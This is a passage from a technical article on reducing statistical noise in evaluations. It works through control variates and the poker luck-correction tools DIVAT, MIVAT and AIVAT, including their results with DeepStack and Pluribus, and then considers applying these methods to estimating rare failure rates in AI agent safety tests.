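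Sharma suggests that the correlation was high because the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the system settled into. The correlation could also be high for agents if the files and the simulated user matter more than the exact wording of the agent's messages. But Sharma measured averages over a whole economy, and rare failures probably depend more on single choices.

### Access and vocabulary

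Sharing token noise requires control over how the model samples, which outside evaluators often lack. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its model provider did not return the same output for the same seed. *ERRAND* (2026), a test of how agents maintain their memory, fixes the seed for the simulated world, but token sampling on the servers still varies, so a rerun reproduces the world but not the individual results. Evaluators in this position can share the environment's noise but must treat the token noise as independent.

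The models also need a common vocabulary, because the evaluator has to match each token in one model to a token in the other. Models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that both requirements limit their method.

### Comparisons that should benefit most

A laboratory that compares its own model before and after a safety fix avoids most of these difficulties. It controls the sampling, both versions normally use the same vocabulary, and a narrow fix should leave most token probabilities nearly unchanged. Comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself, or with the same model under a slightly different system prompt, has the same advantages. Common random numbers would help less if the fix changed the model's writing style, because the transcripts could diverge before the model reaches the decision being tested.

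If the laboratory saved the noise from its tests of the old model, it can check with little compute whether sharing noise is worthwhile. For each trial in which the old model failed, it runs the new model on the same prompt twice, once with the saved noise and once with fresh noise. If the new model fails more often with the saved noise, sharing reduces the variance. In the example with one risky prompt in 100, if a single token decided the outcome, the new model would fail on half of these trials with the saved noise and 5% with fresh noise. A gap that large would be clear from 50 saved failures.

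## Control variates that correct a score for chance events

Duplicate scoring and common random numbers cancel luck by giving two competitors the same draws, so they only help with comparisons. A control variate can also reduce the noise in a single competitor's score. The evaluator estimates how much the lucky or unlucky draws changed the score and subtracts that amount.

### Subtracting a quantity with a known average

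A control variate is a quantity $C$ that is correlated with the score $Y$ and whose average $\mu$ the evaluator already knows. The corrected score is

$$Y' = Y - \beta\,(C - \mu).$$

The subtracted part averages zero, so for any fixed coefficient $\beta$ the corrected score has the same average as $Y$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y') = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,C) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C),$$

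which is smallest when $\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,C)/\mathrm{Var}(C)$. Substituting this value gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y') = \big(1 - \mathrm{Corr}(Y,C)^2\big)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The correlation is squared, so a moderate one helps little. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

White (2010), in *A General Framework for Reducing Variance in Agent Evaluation*, describes a simple card game. The player receives a King or a Queen with equal probability, and wins 4 chips with the King or loses 1 with the Queen. The winnings average 1.5 chips, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Let $C$ be 1 for a King and 0 for a Queen, so its mean $\mu$ is 0.5. The covariance of the winnings and $C$ is 1.25 and the variance of $C$ is 0.25, so the best coefficient is 1.25 / 0.25 = 5. The corrected score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 with a King and −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 with a Queen. No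 noise remains, because the card determines the winnings.

The evaluator usually has to estimate $\beta$. White points out that estimating it from the same trials it corrects adds a bias, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. Estimating it from separate data avoids the bias.

### Correcting a game step by step

Most games have several chance events, with decisions in between. Suppose the player in White's game sees the card and then either folds, losing 1 chip, or bets 8 chips. A second draw settles the bet, which the player wins 75% of the time with a King and 25% with a Queen. Betting therefore wins 4 chips on average with a King and loses 4 with a Queen. On average, a careful player who bets only with a King wins 1.5 chips per hand, while a reckless player who always bets breaks even.

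To correct their scores, an analyst needs a value function $V$, which is a guess at each point in the hand of how it will end on average. Write $h$ for everything that happened before a chance event and $a$ for the event's outcome. At each chance event, the analyst adds the average value before the event and subtracts the value after it:

$$Y' = Y + \sum_{\text{chance events}} \Big( \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid h)\,V(h,a') - V(h,a) \Big).$$

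Suppose the analyst assumes careful play when assigning values. The values are 4 after a King, −1 after a Queen, and 8 or −8 after the second draw. The average before the deal is 1.5.

| Hand | Chips won | Correction for the deal | Correction for the second draw | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, bet, win | 8 | 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 1.5 |
| King, bet, lose | −8 | 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1.5 |
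| Queen, fold | −1 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | none | 1.5 |
| Queen, bet, win | 8 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | −4 − 8 = −12 | −1.5 |
| Queen, bet, lose | −8 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | −4 + 8 = 4 | −1.5 |

With the correction, the careful player scores 1.5 on every hand, so the standard deviation falls from 5.5 to zero. The reckless player's standard deviation falls from 8 to 1.5, and their average is still zero. Telling the two players apart now takes about 1/42 as many hands. The corrected scores also show where the mistake is, because betting with a Queen lowers the score by 3 chips whether or not the bet wins.

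### Why a bad guess adds no bias

The analyst's values were wrong for the reckless player, to whom a Queen is worth −4 chips, not −1, but the corrected average was still right. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) proved in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that this holds for any value function.

The proof takes a few lines. Consider a point $h$ where a chance event is about to happen. Outcome $a$ follows with probability $P(a \mid h)$, so the correction at that point averages

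$$\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid h)\,V(h,a') - \sum_{a} P(a \mid h)\,V(h,a) = 0.$$

The two sums are equal, whatever values $V$ contains and however the players reached $h$. Every correction therefore averages zero, and so does their total.

A bad guess makes the corrected score less precise. If the analyst swapped the two cards' values, giving the King −1 and the Queen 4, the careful player would score 6.5 with a King and −3.5 with a Queen. The average would still be 1.5, but the standard deviation would be 5, twice what it would be with a correction for the second draw alone. If the value function is too high by the same amount everywhere, the scores don't change, because the error cancels in each correction.

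Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that the variance is lowest when $V$ is the true average result for the players being tested, and nearly as low when $V$ is close to it. Any estimator that is unbiased for every possible way of playing can be written in this form, so an analyst who knows only the chance probabilities can't do better with a different kind of formula.

But those probabilities have to be right. If the dealer dealt a King 60% of the time, the careful player would win 2 chips per hand on average. An analyst who assumed 50% would still compute a corrected score of 1.5 on every hand, and because the scores wouldn't vary, this wrong answer would look certain.

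Unbiasedness matters especially in a contest, where players may know how the organizers will score them. For every strategy, the expected corrected score equals the expected winnings, so Burch and colleagues note that a player can't appear better by adapting to the estimator. (The analyst must fix the value function before seeing the hands, as Kim and Sandholm stress.)

A biased estimator doesn't offer this protection. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, describe an earlier tool from the University of Alberta that compared each decision with the one a player should make if they could see all the cards. It penalized a player for betting a very strong hand whenever the opponent held a stronger one. Most of these unavoidable penalties came in the last betting round, so a player could get a better rating by folding slightly profitable hands early.

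### Adding up the luck

The corrections also split each result into luck and skill. The value function starts at some number, changes with every card and every decision, and ends at the actual result, so the result equals the starting value plus the sum of the changes. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, call the changes at chance events "luck", the changes at decisions "skill", and the starting value "position".

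Take the hand in which the reckless player gets a Queen, bets and wins. The value starts at 1.5 and falls by 2.5 when the Queen arrives. The decision to bet lowers it by another 3, from −1 to −4, and the winning draw raises it by 12:

$$1.5 - 2.5 - 3 + 12 = 8.$$

Total luck is the sum of the luck at each step, −2.5 + 12 = 9.5. Subtracting it from the 8 chips won leaves the corrected score of −1.5.

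For the luck to average zero, the value just before each chance event has to be the average of the possible values after it. In games with several players, "skill" includes everyone's decisions, so a player can get a high corrected score because an opponent blundered.

### DIVAT and its reference strategy

Researchers in other fields had already used related corrections. White describes a blackjack method from 2002 that compared a player's winnings with what a near-optimal strategy would have won from the same cards. The method reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 50, but it only works with a single player. A 2001 method for simulated random processes used essentially the same step-by-step formula as Zinkevich and colleagues. Using values from a neural network, this method reduced the variance in a toy combat simulation by a factor of about 1,660.

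Poker is harder because it has no single best move to compare a decision with. How often to bluff, for example, depends on the opponent. Billings and Kan therefore built the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (DIVAT) for two-player limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Under its reference strategy, players bet in proportion to the strength of their cards and never bluff or set traps. The value of a situation is the average result if both players follow this strategy for the rest of the hand. The tool is called "ignorant" because it does not use what earlier bets might reveal about the players' cards.

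In one example, Alfred holds an ace and a king against Betty's seven and six. Alfred is ahead until the last card gives Betty a straight, and he loses 11 small bets (the size of a bet in the first two rounds). The last card reduces his expected share of the pot by 12.7 small bets. DIVAT still puts Alfred ahead by 1.19 small bets. He gains 0.03 before the first shared cards appear and 0.52 from a trap that draws more money into the pot while he is the favorite. Betty then gives up 0.64 by calling a bet when she should have folded. In the last round, both players bet as the reference strategy would, so neither gains.

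Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on 10,000 hands between an expert and a program that the expert knew how to beat. DIVAT cut the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand, so reaching the same precision took 7.2 times fewer hands. After 500 hands, it showed the expert's advantage with a p-value below 0.0001, compared with 0.23 for the plain winnings.

Billings and Kan also tested DIVAT on a match between a program that always called and one that always raised, so the true average difference between them was zero. After 100,000 hands, one was ahead by 0.026 small bets per hand, while the DIVAT estimate of the difference was 0.0009. This is a good check on the proof because neither program plays anything like the reference strategy.

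DIVAT can be combined with duplicate scoring, but the two methods remove some of the same noise. Billings and Kan compared two programs that differed by about 0.11 small bets per hand. Their figures imply that detecting this difference takes about 7,260 hands with plain winnings, 1,740 with duplicate scoring, 1,200 with DIVAT and 900 with both methods, counting both hands of each duplicate deal.

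Even a large reduction in variance may leave too much noise to draw a conclusion. In a 7,030-hand match, a professional beat an Alberta program by 0.048 small bets per hand. After DIVAT's correction for luck, the margin was only 0.011, with a standard error of about 0.025, so the match doesn't establish which player was better. Billings and Kan read the corrected results as showing that the professional gradually learned to exploit the program, which may be true, but the match doesn't establish that either.

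### MIVAT and learned values

DIVAT's reference strategy doesn't carry over to other forms of poker. White and Bowling's Informed Value Assessment Tool (MIVAT) instead learns the value function from past hands.

The analyst chooses some features of a situation, such as the chance that a player's cards beat a random hand, multiplied by the size of the pot. The value function is a weighted sum of these features. For each past hand, the analyst works out the luck in every feature, meaning how far it rose or fell at chance events compared with its average beforehand. If $A$ is the list of these amounts and $Y$ is the winnings, the weights that minimize the variance are

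$$\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(A)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y).$$

This extends the earlier formula for the best coefficient to several control variates at once. The method learns values only for the moments right after a chance event. It defines the value before the event as the average of those values, so the corrections automatically average zero.

White and Bowling tested the learned values on hands that they had not used to fit the weights:

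| Form of poker | Standard deviation of winnings | After correction | Reduction | Hands saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | 5.67 | 2.17 | 62% | 85% |
| Two-player no-limit | 42.3 | 32.4 | 23% | 41% |
| Six-player limit | 28.0 | 22.9 | 18% | 33% |

The version with the 62% reduction used DIVAT's value as one of its features. Learning alone, without that feature, gave a 58% reduction, slightly less than the 61% from DIVAT alone. MIVAT's main advantage is that it also works in games without a reference strategy. White later raised the reduction to 29% in no-limit and 25% in six-player poker, partly by fitting separate weights for different pot sizes and numbers of remaining players.

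White also found that weights chosen to minimize the variance work better than weights chosen to predict the winnings. In two-player limit poker, the standard deviation was 2.11 with the first method and 2.35 with the second. A likely reason is that weights chosen for prediction must also fit the overall level of the winnings, which doesn't affect the corrections.

### What the methods need to know

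Both tools need the probability of every chance event and a complete record of each hand, including cards that a player folded without showing. Billings and Kan had such records because the matches took place on their own server. In ordinary play, folded cards stay hidden, so the Alberta group's program Polaris used DIVAT when both players showed their cards and the plain winnings otherwise. White notes that this mixture is biased. An unbiased version of MIVAT that uses only one player's cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%, far less than MIVAT did with all the cards.

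DIVAT also requires an expert to design the reference strategy. MIVAT requires useful features and many past hands. White and Bowling used 450,000 hands to fit the weights for each two-player game. Whether those hands come from similar players seems to matter little. For hands between a program and humans, the standard deviation was 2.17 with weights fitted to such hands and 2.25 with weights fitted to matches between programs.

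Both tools work without access to the players' strategies, so they can evaluate human professionals, but they can't correct for luck in the players' own random choices. Suppose a player in the King and Queen game always bets with a King and tosses a coin to decide whether to bet with a Queen. This player wins 0.75 chips per hand on average. Even with a perfect value function, the corrected score is 0.75 with a King, 2.25 after folding a Queen and −0.75 after betting with one. The remaining standard deviation of about 1.1 comes entirely from the coin toss, which the method counts as skill.

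In real poker this remaining luck can be substantial. Burch and colleagues had a near-optimal strategy play against itself in Leduc hold 'em, a very small form of poker, and took the value function from the same strategy. Correcting for the cards reduced the standard deviation by only 34%. AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of players whose strategies are known, and it removed nearly all the remaining noise.

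## AIVAT and the player's own random choices

Burch and colleagues' action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT) adds two things to the earlier methods. It corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the analyst knows, and it averages over all the private cards that player could have held. Both additions require the player's full strategy, meaning the probability of every action in every situation, which a poker program can supply but a human can't.

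### Correcting for a player's own choices

In the King and Queen game, the player tosses a coin to decide whether to bet with a Queen. Correcting for the cards alone gave scores of 0.75 with a King, 2.25 after folding a Queen and −0.75 after betting with one. An analyst who knows about the coin can correct for the toss too, because its probabilities are known. Folding a Queen is worth −1 and betting with one is worth −4, so the average before the toss is −2.5. The correction is −2.5 + 1 = −1.5 after a fold and −2.5 + 4 = 1.5 after a bet. Every hand now scores 0.75, which is the player's true average.

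The correction for a player's choice uses the same formula as the correction for a chance event, with the player's probabilities in place of the dealer's, so it also averages zero for any value function $V$.

Betting with Queens still lowers the player's score, since someone who always folded them would score 1.5. But AIVAT spreads that loss over all hands instead of subtracting it only when the coin lands on "bet", so the score depends on the player's strategy rather than on the actions it happened to produce.

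### Averaging over cards the player could have held

The second addition comes from *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008). Suppose a program loses a large pot with a weak pair. It would sometimes have bet the same way with stronger cards, and the opponent, who couldn't see its cards, would have responded the same way. The analyst can therefore work out what the program would have won with each possible hand and take a weighted average. Burch and colleagues call these alternative hands "imaginary observations".

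Calculating the weights requires two ideas from game theory. An *information set* is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, for example because they differ only in the other player's cards. A player's strategy must give the same action probabilities in every situation in an information set. The *reach probability* $\pi(z)$ of a complete hand $z$ is the product of the probabilities of every deal and action in it. It equals $\pi_k(z)\pi_o(z)$, where $\pi_k(z)$ covers the dealer and the player whose strategy is known, and $\pi_o(z)$ covers the opponent.

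If two hands differ only in the known player's cards, the opponent passed through the same information sets and took the same actions in both. The factor $\pi_o$ is then the same for both hands and cancels from the weighted average of the winnings $v$:

$$\frac{\sum_{z'} \pi_k(z')\,\pi_o(z')\,v(z')}{\sum_{z'} \pi_k(z')\,\pi_o(z')} = \frac{\sum_{z'} \pi_k(z')\,v(z')}{\sum_{z'} \pi_k(z')}.$$

The analyst doesn't need to know how the opponent plays. The result is the known player's average winnings, given everything the opponent saw and did, so using it in place of the actual winnings adds no bias and can't increase the variance.

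The analyst does need to know which cards the opponent held. Bowling and colleagues note that their estimators are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when folded cards stay hidden. They also evaluate strategies that nobody played, which works because the opponent's factor cancels there too.

### Base value plus corrections

AIVAT combines the two additions. At each chance event or choice by the known player, let $H$ be the set of situations that differ from the actual one only in the known player's cards, and let $a^*$ be the card or action that followed. The correction is

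$$C_H = \frac{\sum_a \sum_{h \in H} \pi_k(h,a)\,V(h,a)}{\sum_{h \in H} \pi_k(h)} - \frac{\sum_{h \in H} \pi_k(h,a^*)\,V(h,a^*)}{\sum_{h \in H} \pi_k(h,a^*)}.$$

The first fraction is the average value before the event and the second is the average value after it. The estimate for a finished hand $z$ is

$$\text{AIVAT}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z' \in W} \pi_k(z')\,v(z')}{\sum_{z' \in W} \pi_k(z')} + \sum_H C_H,$$

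where $W$ contains the complete hands that differ from $z$ only in the known player's cards. The fraction is the *base value*. If the analyst knows only the dealer's probabilities, AIVAT reduces to MIVAT.

The base value is unbiased, so we only need to show that the corrections average zero. Once play reaches $H$, outcome $a$ follows with probability $\sum_h \pi_k(h,a) / \sum_h \pi_k(h)$. Averaging the second fraction in $C_H$ over these outcome probabilities gives the first fraction.

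### One hand of Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em uses six cards: a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns over one shared card, and a second round follows with bets of four chips. A player whose card pairs the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

In an example from Burch and colleagues, player 1 has the queen of spades and player 2 has the king of spades. Both check (decline to bet), and the shared card is the jack of hearts. Player 1 checks again, player 2 bets, and player 1 calls and loses 5 chips.

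For example, suppose player 1 always checks when there is no bet to call. When facing a bet, player 1 calls with a jack or a king, and with a queen tosses a coin to decide whether to call or fold. The value function is based on the assumption that nobody bets again, which is crude but allowed.

Given the visible cards, player 1 could have held the other jack, either queen or the other king. Player 1 would have won 5 chips with the jack, lost 5 with a queen and tied with the king. Each queen gets half the weight of the other cards, because player 1 calls with a queen only half the time. The base value is the weighted average, (5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.

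The corrections are:

| Event | Average before | Value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 receives a king | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| The shared card is a jack | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Player 1 calls | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The king was bad luck for player 1. The jack was slightly good luck, because the last king would have given player 2 a pair. The call needs a correction because player 1 would have folded half the time with a queen. Player 1's card needs no separate correction, since the base value already averages over it. The checks need no correction because they were certain, and player 2's bet gets none because the analyst doesn't know player 2's strategy.

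The AIVAT score for the hand is 0 + 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0, even though player 1 lost 5 chips. The score would also be 0 if player 1 had folded the queen, or had held the other jack and won 5 chips. But if player 1's strategy were to always call with a queen, the score would be −1.

The average before the shared card includes the possibility that player 1 held the jack of hearts. Running MIVAT on each imaginary hand would leave out that possibility, because it conflicts with the shared card dealt later. AIVAT instead uses every holding that was possible at the time of each event.

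### How much noise AIVAT removes

Burch and colleagues compared the methods on 100,000 hands for each Leduc match and a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The analyst knew one player's strategy. The table gives the standard deviation per hand in chips.

| Match | Winnings | MIVAT | MIVAT with imaginary observations | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium strategy against itself | 3.513 | 2.327 | 1.928 | 0.006 |
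| Leduc, equilibrium strategy against a random caller and raiser | 5.761 | 4.412 | 4.295 | 1.437 |
| No-limit hold'em, program against itself | 25.96 | 21.29 | 16.07 | 8.10 |

In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT needs about ten times fewer hands than plain winnings to reach the same precision, while MIVAT with imaginary observations needs about 2.6 times fewer.

Burch and colleagues were surprised that knowing just one player's strategy removed 99.8% of the standard deviation in the first match. This was probably because both players used an equilibrium strategy, where neither can gain by changing strategy. A player in equilibrium randomizes only between actions that are equally good on average, so the opponent's uncorrected choices hardly affected the score. Those choices add noise when the opponent makes mistakes at random.

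The reduction in variance also depends on the value function. Let $q(a)$ be the true average result after outcome $a$ of a random event, and $V(a)$ the analyst's guess. The event contributes $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ to the variance of the score without a correction, and $\mathrm{Var}(q-V)$ with one. A perfect guess leaves no noise from that event, and larger errors leave more. If $\mathrm{Var}(q-V)$ is greater than $\mathrm{Var}(q)$, the correction makes the score noisier.

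This probably explains an odd result in the second match. When the analyst also knew the random player's strategy, the standard deviation rose from 1.437 to 1.782, so the same precision would take 54% more hands. Knowing that strategy allowed more corrections, but the values used for them came from equilibrium play and poorly predicted what would happen after the random player's actions, so some corrections added variance.

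In no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues took their values from a simplified version of the game that didn't distinguish most card situations. MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by only 18% with these values, compared with 23% with White and Bowling's learned values. A better value function would presumably have improved AIVAT's result too.

### DeepStack against professionals

The program DeepStack could supply a much better value function, because it estimates the value of every possible holding as it plays. In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against it. *DeepStack* reports that the program won 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or about 49 big blinds per 100 hands. That is more than five times the margin by which Claudico lost.

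AIVAT changed the estimate only slightly, to 486 mbb, but made it far more precise. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives a margin of error of 220 mbb for the plain winnings and 40 mbb for AIVAT. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which means the same precision takes 44 times fewer hands. The rounded margins of error imply a factor closer to 30, which is still much larger than in their own no-limit experiments.

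The extra precision mattered most for individual opponents. Eleven professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the eleven lost an estimated 70 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 119. Two others lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every time. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how DeepStack would do against the strongest professionals.

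### Pluribus, which lost chips but came out ahead

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. In one experiment, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. According to Kim and Sandholm, Pluribus lost 70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, it was ahead by 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.

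The two results are compatible, because if Pluribus's true average were a win of 48 mbb, plain winnings of −70 or worse would occur in about 9% of such experiments. But the evidence that Pluribus was ahead is only moderate. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the program's favor. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just short of significance at the 5% level.

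In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Combining the two experiments gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.004, so luck is unlikely to explain Pluribus's winnings.

The second experiment also used a form of duplicate scoring (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. Because the copy plays against five identical copies, its true average is zero, so the subtraction reduces noise without adding bias.

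AIVAT couldn't rank the professionals against each other because most of their hands barely involved Pluribus, leaving little to correct for except the cards. For individual players, Brown and Sandholm instead subtracted what Pluribus's precomputed strategy would win on average with the same private cards. They paid the professionals between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their luck-adjusted results.

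Even a corrected average can depend on a few hands. The professionals accidentally played 13 more hands than the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm left these out, although including them would have raised Pluribus's estimated win from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb.

### A value function fitted to the test data

AIVAT is provably unbiased for any value function, but Kim and Sandholm show that relying on this guarantee can be badly misleading. They took the 10,000 hands from the first Pluribus experiment and freely chose a value for every situation in them. They corrected only for the cards because they didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities.

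First, they adjusted the values to make the corrected scores scatter as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb per hand, with standard errors of 25 to 113. They cannot all have won, because one player's winnings are the others' losses.

Next, they adjusted the values to make a chosen player's result as significant as possible in a chosen direction. After ten rounds of adjustment for each case, they could make every player appear to have either won or lost. All 28 p-values were below 10⁻⁶³.

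These results don't contradict the proof, which assumes that the values don't depend on the cards dealt in the test. Suppose an analyst has records of 100 hands of the King and Queen game, in which the player received 55 Kings. If the analyst then sets the value of a Queen 100 chips above that of a King, each King adds 50 chips to the corrected score and each Queen subtracts 50. The total rises by 500 chips, or 5 per hand. This is a bias because the analyst chose the values after counting the Kings. If the same values had been fixed before the test, an excess of Queens would have been as likely to lower the score as an excess of Kings was to raise it.

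With only two values to choose, the trick is easy to spot, because the corrections of 50 chips make the scores scatter widely. In no-limit hold'em, most hands pass through situations that occur in no other hand. An analyst who can set a separate value for each situation can therefore adjust each hand's score almost independently and bring all the scores close to the same number, which makes the standard error look tiny. Minimizing the scatter doesn't limit the average, which is presumably how the average ended up near 2,000 mbb.

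The unbiasedness proof therefore rules out manipulation by the players but not by the analyst. Kim and Sandholm conclude that analysts must fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the original Pluribus results were correct.

An analyst without earlier data can still follow the rule by splitting the test. In a separate experiment, Kim and Sandholm divided the 10,000 hands into ten parts and scored each part with values learned from the other nine, so no hand affected the values used to score it. Splitting the test prevents a false result but doesn't guarantee a smaller standard error. With one learning method, the standard error was 99 mbb, compared with 88 mbb for plain winnings.

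### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm also propose a way to limit the effect of a poor value function. Some learning methods give a variance for each value as well as a best guess. The analyst can carry these variances through the AIVAT formula to estimate the variance of each hand's corrected score. Each hand is then weighted by one divided by that variance, so the least reliable corrections count least.

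In their main experiment, weighting reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb, so the same precision required 43% fewer hands. The 99 mbb figure is for the unweighted version of the method, which was noisier than plain winnings with no correction. Compared with plain winnings, weighting saved about 27% of the hands. The published AIVAT analysis, which used Pluribus's action probabilities, had a standard error of 25 mbb, so knowing the program's strategy helped far more than weighting did.

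Weighting can also bias the result. If $w$ is a hand's weight and $Y'$ its corrected score, the bias in a large sample is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, Y')}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Suppose small and large pots are equally common, and a player wins an average of 10 chips in small pots and loses an average of 10 in large ones. The true average is zero. If the estimated variance is nine times as high for large pots, they get one-ninth the weight of small pots, and the weighted average is a win of 8 chips.

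Kim and Sandholm estimated a bias of only 3 mbb in their main experiment, much less than the 24 mbb by which weighting reduced the standard error. They argue that weighting is unbiased with all three learning methods they tried, because the estimated uncertainty depends on the situation, not on how the hand ended. Their results for the other two methods contradict this. With those methods, weighting changed Pluribus's estimated result from a loss of 80 mbb to almost exactly zero, and the estimated bias was 80 mbb. They overlook that some situations are more profitable than others, so weights that depend only on the situation can still be correlated with the score. Weighting lowered the standard error by just 9 mbb for these two methods, far too little to justify a bias of that size.

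## Luck correction applied to safety tests

Burch and colleagues designed AIVAT for poker, but the method only needs random steps with known odds and an estimate, at each point, of the final outcome. A safety test of an AI agent can provide both. In one respect, it suits the method better than a poker match against professionals, because the evaluator runs the simulated user, the tools and often the model itself, and so can learn the odds behind nearly every step.

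No published safety evaluation appears to have used an AIVAT-style estimator. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes the usual practice as brute force, in which evaluators run the model many times, label every run and count the failures. One of its examples is OpenAI's system card for the older o1 model, which reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts.

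Researchers have applied AIVAT to language models only in poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that AIVAT reduced variance about 30-fold compared with duplicate scoring alone, so 5,000 hands with AIVAT were about as informative as 150,000 without it. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, testing one configuration cost $350 to $1,500 instead of $10,500 to $45,000.

### From a poker hand to a transcript

| In poker | In an agent test | What the evaluator needs |
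|---|---|---|
| The deal | The draw of a scenario | A list or generator with known probabilities |
| Later cards | The simulated user's messages | The user model's token probabilities, or the ability to rerun its turn |
| Later cards | Tool results | Faults injected at a set rate, or the ability to rerun the tool |
| The known player's strategy | The tested model's token probabilities | Access to these probabilities, or the ability to rerun the model from a saved point |
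| The value function | The predicted probability of failure, given a partial transcript | Labeled transcripts from earlier tests |
| Chips won | 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise | A judge |

An evaluator who doesn't know the odds of a step can rerun it instead. After the simulated user sends a message, the evaluator has the user model write 20 alternatives and uses their average predicted failure probability as the value before the event. The alternatives come from the same distribution as the real message, so the correction still averages zero. The noise it adds shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. The same method works for the tested model's own turns, where an exact average over tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step would be impractical. It may not work through a commercial interface that hides the model's reasoning, because the saved point from which the turn is rerun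 is then incomplete.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards that a player could have held. The nearest equivalent in an agent test is the model's hidden reasoning. But if the judge sees only the model's actions, the same actions get the same score whatever reasoning led to them, so averaging over the reasoning doesn't change the result.

The value function is probably the hardest part to obtain. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a similar function for mental-health conversations, a model that reads a partial dialogue and predicts the user's later behavior, such as whether they return within a set number of days. A safety evaluator would have to predict failures instead, and at a 1% failure rate, only about ten of 1,000 labeled transcripts would contain one. Transcripts from weaker models that fail more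 often could help, because inaccurate predictions don't add bias.

The user's probabilities must also be right at each turn, given the conversation so far. Some simulators instead steer the user with a label for the whole conversation, such as "the customer will end up angry". *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows that this can bias the results when the tested agent differs from the one whose conversations supplied the labels. The variance also grows with the number of turns $T$, by at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$, where $\eta$ is the least variance that the label's distortion adds at any turn. If $\eta$ is 0.1, this lower bound is 5.7 after 20 turns and 116 after 50. It seems safer for the evaluator to toss a coin with known odds and tell the simulated user to escalate if it lands heads.

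### A user who sometimes escalates

Suppose the simulated user escalates in 10% of runs, perhaps by threatening to complain to the model's operator. The model fails in 8% of those runs and in 0.1% of the others, so its failure rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.89%. Give the evaluator a perfect value function, which is 0.0089 before the user's decision and then either 0.08 or 0.001. The corrected scores are:

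| Run | Score | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User escalates, model fails | 1 | −0.0711 | 0.9289 |
| User escalates, no failure | 0 | −0.0711 | −0.0711 |
| No escalation, model fails | 1 | 0.0079 | 1.0079 |
| No escalation, no failure | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |

If 120 of 1,000 users escalate instead of the expected 100, the correction subtracts about 1.6 failures from the count. This adjustment is right, but it hardly makes the estimate more precise. It reduces the variance per run by about 6%, from 0.00882 to 0.00826, and the standard error by 3%. In 1,000 runs, luck in the number of escalations changes the failure count by about 0.75 (one standard deviation), while all other luck changes it by about 2.9.

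The evaluator could get the same 6% without any value function by having the user escalate in exactly 100 of the 1,000 runs. (Making the user escalate more often than that is a form of importance sampling.)

The correction also doesn't help when no runs fail. If none of the 1,000 runs failed and 120 users escalated, the corrected failure rate would be −0.16%. The estimator is still unbiased, but someone who needs an upper bound has to use the rule of three instead.

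### Why most of the variance remains

A better predictor removes more. Take one that flags 2% of runs and catches 90% of failures, for a model with a failure rate of 1%, and assume the evaluator knows how often it flags runs on average. The covariance between flag and failure is 0.009 − 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0088, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}^2 = \frac{0.0088^2}{(0.01 \times 0.99)(0.02 \times 0.98)} \approx 0.40.$$

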